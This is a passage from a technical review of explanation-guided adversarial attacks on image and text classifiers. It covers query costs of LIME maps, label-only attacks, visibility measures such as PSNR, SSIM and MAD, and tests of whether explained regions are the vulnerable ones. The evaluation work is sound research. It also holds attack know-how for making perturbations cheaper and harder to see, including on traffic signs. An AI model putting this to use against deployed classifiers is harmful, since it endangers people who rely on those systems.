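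Counting each failure as 3,000 queries raises the Inception-v3 averages for random search to about 1,240 over the whole picture and 1,020 inside the mask. The saving grows from 179 queries to about 220, still far fewer than a default LIME map requires. The mask also increased the number of successes from 343 to 356 out of 410. With a 1,000-query map for every picture, each of those 13 extra successes would require about 25,000 queries. An attacker could reduce this number by first attacking every picture without a map, then making maps only for the 67 on which the attack failed.

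Leaving out failures can also understate a better attack's advantage, because its average includes hard pictures on which the weaker attack failed. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by comparing the two methods only on pictures where both succeeded. The table gives the average number of queries for random search inside and outside the mask on Inception-v3.

| Pictures | Inside, all successes | Outside, all successes | Inside, solved by both | Outside, solved by both |
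|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 639 | 839 | 412 | 783 |
| Vehicles | 681 | 917 | 414 | 906 |
| Traffic signs | 998 | 1,096 | 680 | 1,084 |

For traffic signs, the advantage of searching inside the mask rather than outside it grows from 98 queries to 404. Searching outside the mask is a weak baseline, though, because an attacker without a map would search the whole picture or a random part of it. Xiang and colleagues also tried random areas covering 20% to 80% of the picture. On pictures where both methods succeeded, searching inside the mask took 181 to 279 fewer queries than searching those areas. That saving would exceed the number of queries needed for a 150-query map, but not for a 1,000-query map.

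Comparing methods only on pictures that both solve ignores those that just one solves, which may be where a map helps most. In the traffic-sign comparison, this leaves out 46% of the pictures. Plotting success rate against queries avoids the problem if the query count includes those spent on the map. An attack with a 1,000-query map would then have a success rate of zero for the first 1,000 queries.

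### Splitting a label-only budget: LimeAttack

With label-only access, both the map and the search need more queries. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies how to divide a small query budget between them. The method attacks text classifiers, unlike LIME-Attack, the image attack described earlier. LimeAttack replaces words with synonyms until the classifier returns the wrong label, such as "negative" for a positive film review. It must change fewer than 10% of the words and make at most 100 queries.

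For a text of n words, LimeAttack makes n partly masked copies and fits LIME's linear surrogate to the labels the target model returns for them. It then tries synonyms for the highest-ranked words first, carrying ten candidate texts from one round to the next. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 18 words, so the explanation uses about 18 of the 100 queries allowed and leaves about 82 for the search.

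At this budget, LimeAttack had a higher success rate than four other label-only attacks in all 15 tests, by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Those attacks also search differently, so a better test of the map is to replace LIME's ranking with a random one. Zhu and colleagues did this on two sets of film reviews, with a budget of 1,000 queries. LIME raised the success rate from 30.1% to 39.3% on one set and from 32.1% to 36.5% on the other. The average number of queries fell slightly on both, from 157 to 153 and from 148 to 133, so the map seems to have saved more queries than it used.

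When the classifier returned scores, LIME did no better than deleting one word at a time, which had a similar success rate and changed slightly fewer words. With label-only access, deleting a single word almost never changes the label, so single-word deletion can't rank the words.

The map uses more of the query budget on longer texts. In one 36-word example, LimeAttack used 39 queries, while three of the other attacks needed six each. At one query per word, the map would have taken 36 of the 39. Another dataset averages 151 words per text, so a full map of an average text would exceed the 100-query budget. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how the attack handles this.

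Zhu and colleagues also compared LimeAttack with TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, with no limit on queries. On news articles averaging 43 words, LimeAttack succeeded more often but needed 879 queries to TextFooler's 44. They attribute the extra queries to ranking words without scores. But ranking at one query per word accounts for only about 43 of the 879, so most of the queries must come from the search.

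### What carries over to images

With label-only access, hiding one superpixel of an image rarely changes the winning label, so occlusion gives nearly every region a score of zero. LIME hides many superpixels at once, which changes the label more often. The labels are most informative when about half the altered copies keep the original one, so a tester may have to hide more or less than half the picture.

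LimeAttack's sample size is less suitable for images. With one query per superpixel, LIME would have to estimate 61 numbers (one coefficient per superpixel and a constant) from 60 yes-or-no answers for a typical photograph. Even if half the copies kept the original label, the standard error of a superpixel's effect would be about 0.13, so hiding it would have to lower the chance of keeping the label by about 26 percentage points, or two standard errors, to stand out clearly. A single word may have that much influence in a short review, but the evidence for an object in a photograph often covers several superpixels.

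An image attacker also has more work left after finding the right region than a text attacker has after finding the right word. Replacing a word is a large change that can flip the label by itself, but a faint change to one superpixel rarely does.

### Recent label-only attacks on images

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) puts practical query limits at a few hundred to a few thousand. A default LIME map could use up most or all of that allowance. The paper's attack, TEA, starts with a picture of the target class and blends it towards the original for as long as the target label holds. It preserves the outlines in the starting picture while changing the smoother areas, first across the whole picture and then in patches. The mask marking these outlines takes no queries because an edge detector computes it from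 the starting picture alone.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images and four networks, TEA took an average of 251 queries to reduce the L2 distance from the original by 60%, while the next-best attack, AHA, took 845. The attacks use different search methods, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the edge mask.

Even with this improvement, 1,000 queries were too few to make a subtle change. The median L2 distance on ResNet50 was still 41 with TEA, including refinement by another attack, and 52 with AHA. A distance of 41 is a typical change of about 0.11 per value, more than twice the limit of 0.05 in many of the score-based tests described earlier. After 5,000 queries, both methods reached about 18, a typical change of just under 0.05. A 1,000-query map would use a fifth of those 5,000 queries.

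*ADBA*, by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, reduces the number of queries needed to choose a direction for the perturbation. One version of this label-only attack needs an average of four queries to decide which of two directions is better. A default LIME map uses 1,000 queries, enough for about 250 of these comparisons.

*SeRI* finds sensitive regions by strengthening and weakening an existing perturbation, and has a separate query budget for doing so. The example command in its public code allows 800 queries for the main attack and 200 for finding regions. To check whether those 200 queries are worthwhile, a tester can compare the result with that of the main attack running alone for all 1,000. Both attacks have the same total budget, so the tester doesn't need to estimate the map's value.

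## Judging whether the perturbation is less visible

Researchers studying localised attacks usually judge visibility with a formula, because that is much quicker than asking people to look at thousands of pictures. Many of these formulas give a better score simply because an attack changes fewer pixels, so a better score doesn't always mean the perturbation is harder to see.

### How much of the gain comes from area

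Suppose a picture has d values and an attack changes a share p of them, each by ε. Then

L2 = ε√(pd).

A 256-by-256 colour picture has 196,608 values. Changing all of them by ε = 0.05 gives an L2 of 22.17, and changing 35.5% of them by the same amount gives about 13.2. Dai and colleagues report that the attack by Moon and colleagues had an L2 of 22.17 without a mask and 13.47 with a mask that left 35.5% of the pixels open to change. These figures nearly match the calculated ones, so the mask's area accounts for the whole reduction.

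If an attack keeps L2 fixed instead, each change has to grow by a factor of 1/√p. When the mask covers 35.5% of the picture, changes of 0.05 become 0.084. The table shows what happens to each measure when a mask covers a quarter of the picture.

| Measure | Same change per value | Same L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values changed | −75% | −75% |
| Mean change over the picture | −75% | −50% |
| L2 | −50% | no change |
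| L∞ | no change | +100% |

The first two measures improve in both cases, even when the remaining changes are twice as strong. A paper that reports only those two will therefore almost always show a gain from localisation.

L2 also grows with the size of the picture. Dai and colleagues list an L2 of 25.35 for Square Attack at ε = 0.05. That is more than a 256-by-256 picture allows, but just under the maximum of 25.9 for the 299-by-299 pictures that Inception-v3 normally takes. Part of the L2 gap between Square Attack and the attack by Moon and colleagues is therefore probably due to different picture sizes.

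### What PSNR, SSIM and MAD measure

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared change (MSE). For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE), where MSE = L2² / d.

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. It is the L2 distance corrected for image size and put on a logarithmic scale. It ignores where the changes are, so noise in a clear sky gets the same score as equally strong noise in long grass, even though the noise in the sky is easier to see.

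The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the mean brightness, variance and covariance of two images, usually in small windows. Identical windows score 1. If an attack adds random noise of ±0.05 to a perfectly smooth window, SSIM falls to about 0.26 with the usual constants. In a textured window whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise lowers it only to 0.97.

People likewise notice a faint change by its contrast with its surroundings, so the variation already present in fur or grass hides it. This is the main reason for keeping noise off a smooth background, as Xiang and colleagues recommend. But an explanation can also select a smooth region, such as the face of a road sign in front of trees. The mask then moves the noise from the trees, which would hide it, to the sign, where it is easier to see.

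SSIM is weak at detecting uniform shifts. Brightening a smooth grey window from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a score of 0.995, although the L2 distance is the same as for the noise that scored 0.26. This favours attacks that shift whole superpixels. SSIM detects the change only in windows that cross the edge of a superpixel, and a viewer may notice that edge.

Most apparent distortion (MAD) combines two calculations. For faint distortions, it estimates where a difference in brightness would be visible and weights the local errors accordingly. For obvious distortions, it splits both pictures into bands of coarse and fine detail and compares statistics such as the local standard deviation and skewness. It gives more weight to the result that suits the level of distortion. A score of 0 means the pictures are identical. MAD accounts for texture, but it does not model which object a viewer will look at.

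### How well the measures match human ratings

The evidence for MAD comes largely from one experiment. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) showed 18 people 360 adversarial examples, each beside its original. The viewers rated every perturbation on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the average rating.

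| Measure | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that L0, L2 and L∞ are unsuitable for judging visibility. Their data support this for L∞, but L2 ranked the pictures better than SSIM did. L2 tied with PSNR because the two always give the same ranking when all the pictures are the same size. MAD performed best, by a small margin.

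We can learn little about localisation from this experiment. Fezza and colleagues started from only 12 photographs and used six gradient attacks that change the whole picture, at strengths ranging from invisible to very annoying. Almost any sensible measure can put such a range in roughly the right order. Comparing a few strong changes with many faint ones is harder, and they didn't test that.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran a larger study with more kinds of perturbation in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They collected ratings from 60 people on 10,586 pairs of images, using 12 attacks, including some that change scattered pixels and one that changes square blocks. Viewers had five seconds to spot a difference. If they saw none, they looked at a map of the differences amplified by up to 20 times, so the ratings also distinguish between perturbations too faint to see directly.

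PSNR did best overall among the existing measures, but both of its correlations with the ratings were below 0.89, compared with about 0.96 in the earlier experiment. In one example, PSNR was higher for a noisy picture (28.35 dB) than for a slightly warped one (27.36 dB), but viewers rated the noisy picture less stealthy (0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.58). Liu and colleagues also observe that attacks on scattered pixels are often easier to notice than other attacks, even though they change far fewer pixels. A low L0 is therefore poor evidence that people won't see a perturbation.

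### Saliency Attack with a limit on visibility

Dai and colleagues chose MAD as their main measure and counted an attack as a strict success only if it changed the label with a MAD of 30 or less. The table shows their results on Inception-v3 with up to 10,000 queries per picture. TVDBA is an attack that includes SSIM in its objective, and "masked" means the attack could change only the salient object.

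| Attack | Success | Strict success | L2 | Pixels changed | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.63 | 3.4% | 12.62 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 25.35 | 99.0% | 57.74 |
| Square Attack, masked | 96.0% | 22.8% | 14.56 | 34.3% | 38.65 |
| Moon and colleagues | 98.5% | 14.8% | 22.17 | 100.0% | 53.01 |
| Moon and colleagues, masked | 96.0% | 12.6% | 13.47 | 35.5% | 45.44 |
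| TVDBA | 96.9% | 23.7% | 10.83 | 19.8% | 37.87 |
| Boundary Attack | 100.0% | 30.2% | 58.82 | 99.7% | 71.61 |

Saliency Attack changed the label less often than the other attacks but had by far the highest strict success rate. Masking alone raised the strict success rate of Square Attack from 2.4% to 22.8%, but lowered that of the attack by Moon and colleagues from 14.8% to 12.6%.

That drop is surprising, because the mask improved the MAD score on 68.1% of the pictures and lowered the average by about eight points. The drop is partly due to the masked attack failing more often, but even among successful attacks, the share with a MAD of 30 or less fell from 15.0% to 13.1%. The mask must have helped mainly with pictures that were far above the threshold, and made some of the least visible perturbations more visible. This may be because a nearly uniform change to a whole picture has few visible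 edges, while the same change inside a mask leaves an outline around the object.

Average MAD can be misleading too. Boundary Attack had the worst average but the second-highest strict success rate, presumably because it made some perturbations very faint and left others very strong when it ran out of queries. The greedy search with the smallest blocks had an average MAD of only 4.84, but that average covers the 35.4% of pictures on which it succeeded.

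Most of Saliency Attack's advantage comes from its search, which splits blocks and stops as soon as the label changes. Dai and colleagues ran it on 1,000 pictures with three different areas to search:

| Area | Success | Strict success | Pixels changed | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient object only | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% | 12.88 |
| Whole picture | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.35 |
| Background only | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% | 21.58 |

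Without a mask, the strict success rate was still 79.6%, which is 6.6 percentage points lower than with one. Even when the search could change only the background, it did far better than the other attacks in the main comparison.

The threshold of 30 is a weak point because Dai and colleagues set it by looking at examples from Boundary Attack, which spreads its perturbation over the whole picture. They didn't check whether a MAD of 30 is equally hard to see when the change is a small block on a dog's ear. In their plots for thresholds of 20 and 40, Saliency Attack also led for most of the query range, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

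The comparison also did not require the rival attacks to be subtle, and Square Attack and the attack by Moon and colleagues change nearly every value by the full 0.05 allowed. A fairer test would lower the allowance for each attack until its success rate matched Saliency Attack's, then compare the pictures. The gap would probably shrink, because the attack by Moon and colleagues still succeeded on 81.3% of pictures at ε = 0.01, where its L2 could not have exceeded about 5.

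### When PSNR and MAD disagree

Xiang and colleagues measured PSNR and MAD with and without a Grad-CAM mask. A higher PSNR and a lower MAD are better.

| Target and search | PSNR, whole picture | PSNR, masked | MAD, whole picture | MAD, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, gradient estimation | 38.99 | 42.04 | 8.72 | 11.78 |
| Inception-v3, gradient estimation | 42.11 | 42.65 | 9.27 | 6.68 |
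| ResNet50, random search | 32.49 | 32.94 | 51.65 | 44.91 |
| Inception-v3, random search | 31.94 | 32.81 | 64.84 | 55.20 |

The measures agree in three of the four tests. In the fourth, gradient estimation on ResNet50, the mask improved PSNR by about 3 dB but worsened MAD by about 3 points. A 3 dB rise corresponds to halving the mean squared change, as would happen if the attack changed half as many values by the same amount. The paper doesn't explain why MAD got worse, but the remaining changes may have been stronger or in more conspicuous places.

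The disagreement may be too small for anyone to see. When Xiang and colleagues shrank clean pictures from 299 to 224 pixels across and enlarged them again, the slightly blurred results had an average MAD of 8.52 and a PSNR of 37.47. Both ResNet50 scores for gradient estimation are close to these values. A tester can interpret an unfamiliar MAD score by resizing clean pictures in the same way and comparing the scores.

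A single pair of pictures can also give the wrong impression of what an attack usually does. In the example Xiang and colleagues show for gradient estimation on ResNet50, the MAD is 12.49 without the mask and 2.22 with it, which is the opposite of the average result.

In the random-search tests, the strength of the changes affected MAD more than the mask did. The mask lowered the average MAD on ResNet50 by only about seven points. In the single-image comparison mentioned earlier, changing pixels by 10 out of 255 per step instead of turning them white lowered MAD from 39.79 to 7.96.

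### Masks in the centre of the picture

In a study presented at the 2025 FLAIRS conference, Reddy and Gujral measured how visibility, success and computation change as a mask shrinks. They tested PGD and two other white-box attacks on Inception-v3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of fixed size, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a small L2 change. Without a mask, the success rates were 76% for FGSM, 100% for PGD and 82% for C&W. For FGSM, success meant only that the model's confidence fell by at least half. The other columns show the change relative to the same attack without a mask, and γ describes the size of the mask.

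| Attack | γ | Success | Mean change per value | SSIM | Range of changes | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.75 | 72% | −43% | +4.00% | 0% | – |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 60% | −74% | +7.00% | 0% | – |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 22% | −94% | +8.66% | 0% | – |
| PGD | 0.75 | 100% | −21% | −0.02% | +41% | +66% |
| PGD | 0.50 | 84% | −43% | −0.01% | +83% | +392% |
| PGD | 0.25 | 36% | −70% | +0.12% | +289% | +2,258% |
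| C&W | 0.75 | 88% | −16% | 0.00% | +12% | +6% |
| C&W | 0.50 | 82% | −42% | 0.00% | +25% | +33% |
| C&W | 0.25 | 72% | −60% | +0.01% | +114% | +589% |

Reddy and Gujral define γ as the share of pixels that the attack may change, but the FGSM results suggest that it was the mask's width as a share of the picture's width. FGSM changes every value in the mask by the same amount, so the mean change should fall in proportion to the mask's area. If γ is a width, the area is γ², and the mean change should fall by 44%, 75% and 94%, which almost exactly matches the reported results. The smallest mask would then cover about 6% of the picture, not a quarter. FGSM's mean change fell only because the mask covered a smaller area, and its success rate also fell sharply.

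PGD and C&W made up for the smaller area with stronger changes. If L2 had stayed the same, the mean change would have fallen by 25%, 50% and 75%. It fell by slightly less than that for both attacks, so L2 probably didn't improve, assuming the changes inside the mask kept a similar pattern. SSIM barely changed either. Reddy and Gujral claim in their abstract that localised attacks achieve higher PSNR and better SSIM, but their results show a consistent improvement only for FGSM.

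Two columns of the original results are hard to trust. The reported PSNR changes are around a hundred-thousandth of a percent, although cutting FGSM's area to a sixteenth should raise PSNR by 12 dB. The range of PGD's changes grew by 289%, but Reddy and Gujral list a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, which would allow it to double at most. The code may not have enforced the limit as described.

The increase in computation is clearer. It was measured in iterations rather than seconds, but each iteration needs a new gradient, so computing time should grow at about the same rate. With the smallest mask, PGD needed nearly 24 times as many iterations as without a mask, and C&W about seven times as many. C&W kept most of its success rate. Its rise from 82% to 88% with the largest mask amounts to only three of the 50 images.

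### CAMERAS: a penalty instead of a mask

The masks in that study did not depend on the model. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) used an importance map instead. CAMERAS is a white-box method similar to Grad-CAM. It enlarges the picture to several sizes and combines the network's internal maps and gradients from each to produce a more detailed map.

To show what the map could do, Jalwana and colleagues added a penalty to PGD. The attack minimises

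J(x + δ, t) + β‖δ ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂,

where J is small when the model returns the target label t, Ψ is the importance map with values from 0 to 1, and β is 50. The target was the label that the model considered least likely. Changes cost nothing where the map is 1 and the most where it is 0, so the perturbation gathers in the important regions without a hard boundary.

On the ImageNet validation images, this reduced the size of PGD's perturbation against ResNet-50 by 56.5% on average, while the model's confidence in the wrong label stayed at 99.99%. If "size" means the L2 norm and the remaining pixel changes were as strong as before, restricting the perturbation to 19% of each image would produce the same reduction.

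The map may be only partly responsible for the smaller perturbation. Standard PGD keeps the perturbation within a limit but doesn't otherwise minimise it, so a penalty on the whole image might also have shrunk it. Running the attack with a blank or shuffled map would separate the map's effect from the penalty's. Jalwana and colleagues say that their method drastically reduces visibility, but their evidence is a figure with examples, not a test with viewers.

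### Asking people directly

In a recent viewer test, a limit on perturbation size was a poor guide to visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process both pictures and text. All four could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Ten people each saw 40 adversarial examples from these attacks and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the examples from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

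Those percentages rank the attacks but aren't detection rates, because picking 20 pictures out of 40 forces the average to be 50%. A second test mixed 25 perturbed pictures with 25 clean ones and asked viewers to label each. They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at a limit of 16, and 27.4% at a limit of 8. Interpreting such figures also requires the share of clean pictures that viewers wrongly flagged. If that were also 42%, viewers couldn't tell the two apart.

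Viewers in this labelling test saw each picture without the original beside it, which is closer to how people normally see adversarial examples. MAD, SSIM and PSNR compare the altered picture with the original, so they can be affected by differences that nobody would notice without seeing the original.

Localised perturbations range from very obvious to almost invisible. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that confines its changes to a patch and takes visibility into account when choosing where to put it. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared adversarial pictures with clean ones, and correctly identified 4.2% of the IAP examples and 94.5% of those from a rival patch attack. The two attacks also compute their patches differently, so the test doesn't show how much the choice of location contributed to the difference.

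Two other studies suggest ways to design a better test. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that included a clean version of each picture and versions perturbed at four strengths, from 1 to 8 out of 255, which makes it possible to see when viewers begin to do better than chance. *SCOOTER* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", mixes real and adversarial pictures, and includes attention checks.

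### Viewers look at the main object

An importance map usually directs the perturbation to the main object, where people also tend to look first. A faint change to a dog's face may therefore be easier to notice than a stronger one in a corner. Liu and colleagues built this idea into their visibility score, which gives more weight to areas that matter to the meaning of the picture. They say that changes there annoy viewers more. If they are right, concentrating the perturbation in the regions that make an attack efficient also makes it more visible.

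Saliency Attack shows that the search needed larger changes in the background than on the salient object. The background attacks changed 70% more pixels and had worse MAD scores. These results don't show that viewers would notice an equal change more easily in the background, because the perturbations differed in size and MAD doesn't take into account where people look.

How much this matters depends on the picture and the viewer. Fur can hide noise even in the middle of a dog's face, but a smooth cheek or plain road sign can't. Someone comparing two pictures side by side will also search the background, while someone scrolling past may look only at the object.

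None of these viewer studies compared the same attack with and without an explanation-based mask. To do so, researchers would need to adjust the strength of both versions until they succeeded equally often, and include clean pictures to measure false alarms. A third version, with the mask on an equally textured part of the background, would show whether viewers' attention to the main object cancels out the benefit of changing fewer pixels.

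## Checking that the explained region is the vulnerable one

Explanation-guided attacks are based on the assumption that the regions a classifier depends on are also the ones where a small change affects the output most. LIME and similar methods don't test this, because they estimate the effect of removing a region, whereas an attack slightly brightens or darkens its pixels and leaves it recognisable. Importance and vulnerability often coincide, since a region with no influence on the output can't have a large effect either way. But ranking regions by importance can also give the reverse of ranking them by vulnerability.

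### Removing a region and changing it slightly

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, and two regions of the image have 100 pixels each. Pixels in region A have a weight of 0.01 and differ from LIME's fill colour by 0.8. Pixels in region B have a weight of 0.05 and differ from the fill colour by 0.1. A region's LIME score is the number of pixels times the weight times the difference. Replacing the difference with ε = 0.05 gives the effect of an attack that changes every pixel in the region by that amount.

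| Region | Weight | Difference from the fill | LIME score | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

LIME ranks A first, but the attack has five times as much effect in B as in A. If the mask contained only A, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.25 to match the effect of a 0.05 change in B.

The LIME score multiplies the model's sensitivity by the distance between the picture and the fill. Dividing by that distance gives 1 for A and 5 for B, which correctly ranks B as more vulnerable to an attacker. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) proves that integrated gradients and two similar methods also score each pixel by multiplying its difference from a reference value by a second term. Pixels that match the reference value therefore score zero,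 as pixels that match the fill do in LIME.

With a real network, dividing by the distance is risky. The second term describes the model's behaviour on partly filled pictures as well as near the original, and dividing by a small distance magnifies any noise in the score. The division doesn't work at all with the default mean-colour fill, because the differences within a region add up to zero.

Removing a region can also hide its sensitivity when its pixel weights have different signs. Suppose half the pixels in a third region have a weight of 0.05, the other half have −0.05, and all of them differ from the fill by 0.1. Removing the region leaves the output unchanged, so its LIME score is zero. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by 0.25, as much as in B. Fine texture could produce a region like this, and a mask made from the highest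 LIME scores would leave it out.

When a network is very confident, LIME can make the opposite error and give a high score to a region where a small change has almost no effect. The network's output may stay close to 0.99 until most of the evidence is gone, but LIME hides about half the picture at a time, which can remove enough evidence to lower the output.

Importance and vulnerability become more similar as the allowed change to each pixel grows. An attack that can shift every pixel in A by 0.8 has the same effect as removing A. Experiments that turn pixels white are therefore weaker evidence about faint perturbations than experiments that tightly limit the change to each pixel.

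### Regions for comparison

To find out whether a mask works because of its location, a tester needs to repeat the attack on three other areas: the whole picture, everything outside the mask, and random regions of the same size. The pictures, query limit and limit on each change should stay the same.

The run without a mask shows how much the restriction helps or hurts the attack overall. The run outside the mask shows whether the explained region was necessary. The random regions matter most for judging the explanation, because an attacker can choose them without using any queries to compute a map. If they work as well as the explained region, any advantage over perturbing the whole image came from changing a smaller area.

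The complement is often much larger than the mask (92% of the picture if the mask covers 8%), so an attack there may succeed simply because it can change more pixels. A fairer comparison uses a random part of the complement with the same area as the mask.

Random regions should match the mask in shape as well as area, because scattered pixels include a little of every object, while a random group of superpixels may miss the main object. Some overlap with the mask is unavoidable. If the mask covers a quarter of the picture, a random region of the same size contains a quarter of the masked pixels on average. Using several random regions per picture reduces the effect of an unusual one.

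A tester needs random controls even to measure only importance. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words scored highest by a gradient-based saliency map lowered the network's confidence by 72.33%, and using integrated gradients to score the words lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%.

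He et al. call this problem "random dominance". Without the random control, both explanations would have looked good. Random dominance probably occurs because deleting words produces code unlike anything in the network's training data, so its confidence falls regardless of which words are missing. Hiding superpixels can have the same effect on an image classifier.

### Searching inside and outside the explained region

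Xiang and colleagues made the most complete comparison of this kind. They ran random search on Inception-v3 inside the region that Grad-CAM chose on a reference model, outside that region, and in random areas of four sizes. The table gives the success rates. Its last column combines the three categories and includes their separate result for the whole image.

| Area open to the search | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs | All 410 pictures |
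|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained region | 85.65% | 92.15% | 83.33% | 86.8% |
| Complement | 61.30% | 69.61% | 55.13% | 62.2% |
| Random, 20% of the picture | 81.30% | 87.15% | 78.20% | 82.2% |
| Random, 40% | 80.86% | 88.24% | 82.05% | 82.9% |
| Random, 60% | 80.43% | 90.19% | 75.64% | 82.0% |
| Random, 80% | 82.17% | 88.24% | 75.64% | 82.4% |
| Whole picture | – | – | – | 83.7% |

The explained region beat its complement by about 25 percentage points but beat the random areas by only four or five. The larger gap shows that the region contained much of what the search needed. But the comparison with random areas gives a better estimate of what an attacker gains from the map, because the complement is a weak baseline.

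The smaller gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. Xiang and colleagues report how many pictures both methods solved, so the results can be paired. Depending on the size of the random area, 24 to 28 of the 410 pictures could be solved only in the explained region and 6 to 8 only in the random area. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a hundred tests. For animals alone, the split against the largest random areas was 13 to 5, which would occur by chance about one time in ten.

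Surprisingly, the size of the random area made almost no difference. This may be because each area consisted of scattered pixels and so included some of the object at every size. Xiang and colleagues don't describe the shape of the random areas or give the average size of the explained regions, so the two may not have matched in shape or size.

If the comparison turned the chosen pixels white, as the main random-search tests did, it measured something between importance and vulnerability. The map also came from Grad-CAM, so the result doesn't show how well a LIME mask would work.

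Dai and colleagues used a much smaller change, at most 0.05 per value, but left out the random control. In their tests, Saliency Attack averaged 1,958 queries with a 93.6% success rate when searching inside the salient object, 2,563 queries with 95.5% over the whole picture, and 3,128 queries with 78.2% in the background.

The mask therefore cut about 600 queries and lowered the success rate by two percentage points. Dai and colleagues found that the masked and unmasked searches produced the same or almost the same perturbations, so the search usually reached the object even without the mask. Much of the reduction in queries probably came from skipping the background at the start. Testing all 256 starting blocks with both signs takes 512 queries, and a mask that leaves about 35% of the picture open, as in their main test, could remove up to 330 of them.

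The higher average query count outside the object may reflect failed attacks rather than successful attacks that needed more queries. Dai and colleagues don't say whether their averages include failures. If they do, and every failure used all 10,000 allowed queries, successful attacks took an average of about 1,410 queries inside the object and 1,210 outside it.

This test shows that the main object is usually more vulnerable than the background, even though the background is larger. The mask came from a salient-object detector, so the test doesn't evaluate an explanation. The background was also vulnerable, with 78.2% of attacks succeeding outside the object.

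LaVAN, the patch attack mentioned at the start, fooled Inception-v3 with a high success rate using noise that covered about 2% of the image and none of the main object. Because the noise is visible, it can create strong evidence for a new label instead of weakening the evidence for the old one. A LIME map of the original label doesn't show where such new evidence would be effective. An attacker may therefore be able to change the prediction by altering a region that LIME scores at zero, even if hiding that region has no effect.

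### The smallest change that works

Success rates depend on the limit the tester chooses. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this by measuring the smallest change that fools the model when only a chosen set of pixels, S, may change. They call it Robustness-S:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ differs from that of x, and δ = 0 outside S.

A low value means that S is vulnerable. In the linear example, suppose the label changes once the output falls by 0.2. The smallest L2 change that does this is 0.2 divided by the square root of the sum of the region's squared weights. This is 2.0 for region A and 0.4 for region B, so B ranks as more vulnerable.

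The measure can also test the pixels that an explanation leaves out. Robustness-S should be low for a good map's top pixels and high for the rest, because an attacker restricted to the unimportant pixels should need a large change.

The exact minimum is too hard to compute for a large network. Hsieh and colleagues estimated it with PGD, setting every change outside S to zero at each step and using binary search to find the smallest perturbation that succeeded. This estimate is an upper bound on the true minimum. They ranked the pixels with each explanation method, tested the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45%, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. They averaged each result over 100 images.

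Hsieh and colleagues didn't test LIME. The methods they tested that are closest to it are SHAP and leave-one-out. SHAP, like LIME, hides many combinations of features and assigns each feature a share of the change in the output. Leave-one-out is the occlusion method described earlier. The table also includes Greedy-AS, which they designed to do well on Robustness-S. It also includes a deletion test, which replaces the top pixels with random values and measures how much of the model's output remains.

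| Ranking | MNIST, top pixels (lower is better) | ImageNet, top pixels (lower is better) | ImageNet, remaining pixels (higher is better) | ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 31.62 | 219.52 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 18.25 | 143.27 |
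| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 58.46 | 22.29 | 290.10 |
| Random | 193.75 | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 |

On ImageNet, an attacker restricted to SHAP's top pixels needed slightly larger changes than one restricted to random pixels. Leave-one-out was also worse than random on this measure, though it did better than random on the remaining pixels. On MNIST, both methods were far better than random. The datasets may differ because many random pixels in an MNIST image fall near the edges, where digits seldom appear, whereas sensitive pixels are spread more widely across a photograph.

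SHAP had the best deletion score on ImageNet and the worst Robustness-S of the six rankings in the table. It was good at finding pixels whose removal lowers the output, but poor at finding those where a small change flips the label. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its deletion score came from meaningless pixels that happened to be vulnerable to perturbations. But if these pixels had been especially vulnerable to small changes, SHAP should have done well on Robustness-S too.

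These results are a reason for caution about LIME, but they don't establish how well it would perform. All the tests rank individual pixels, while a LIME mask consists of whole superpixels. In addition, SHAP and leave-one-out used black as their fill, and another fill could change their rankings.

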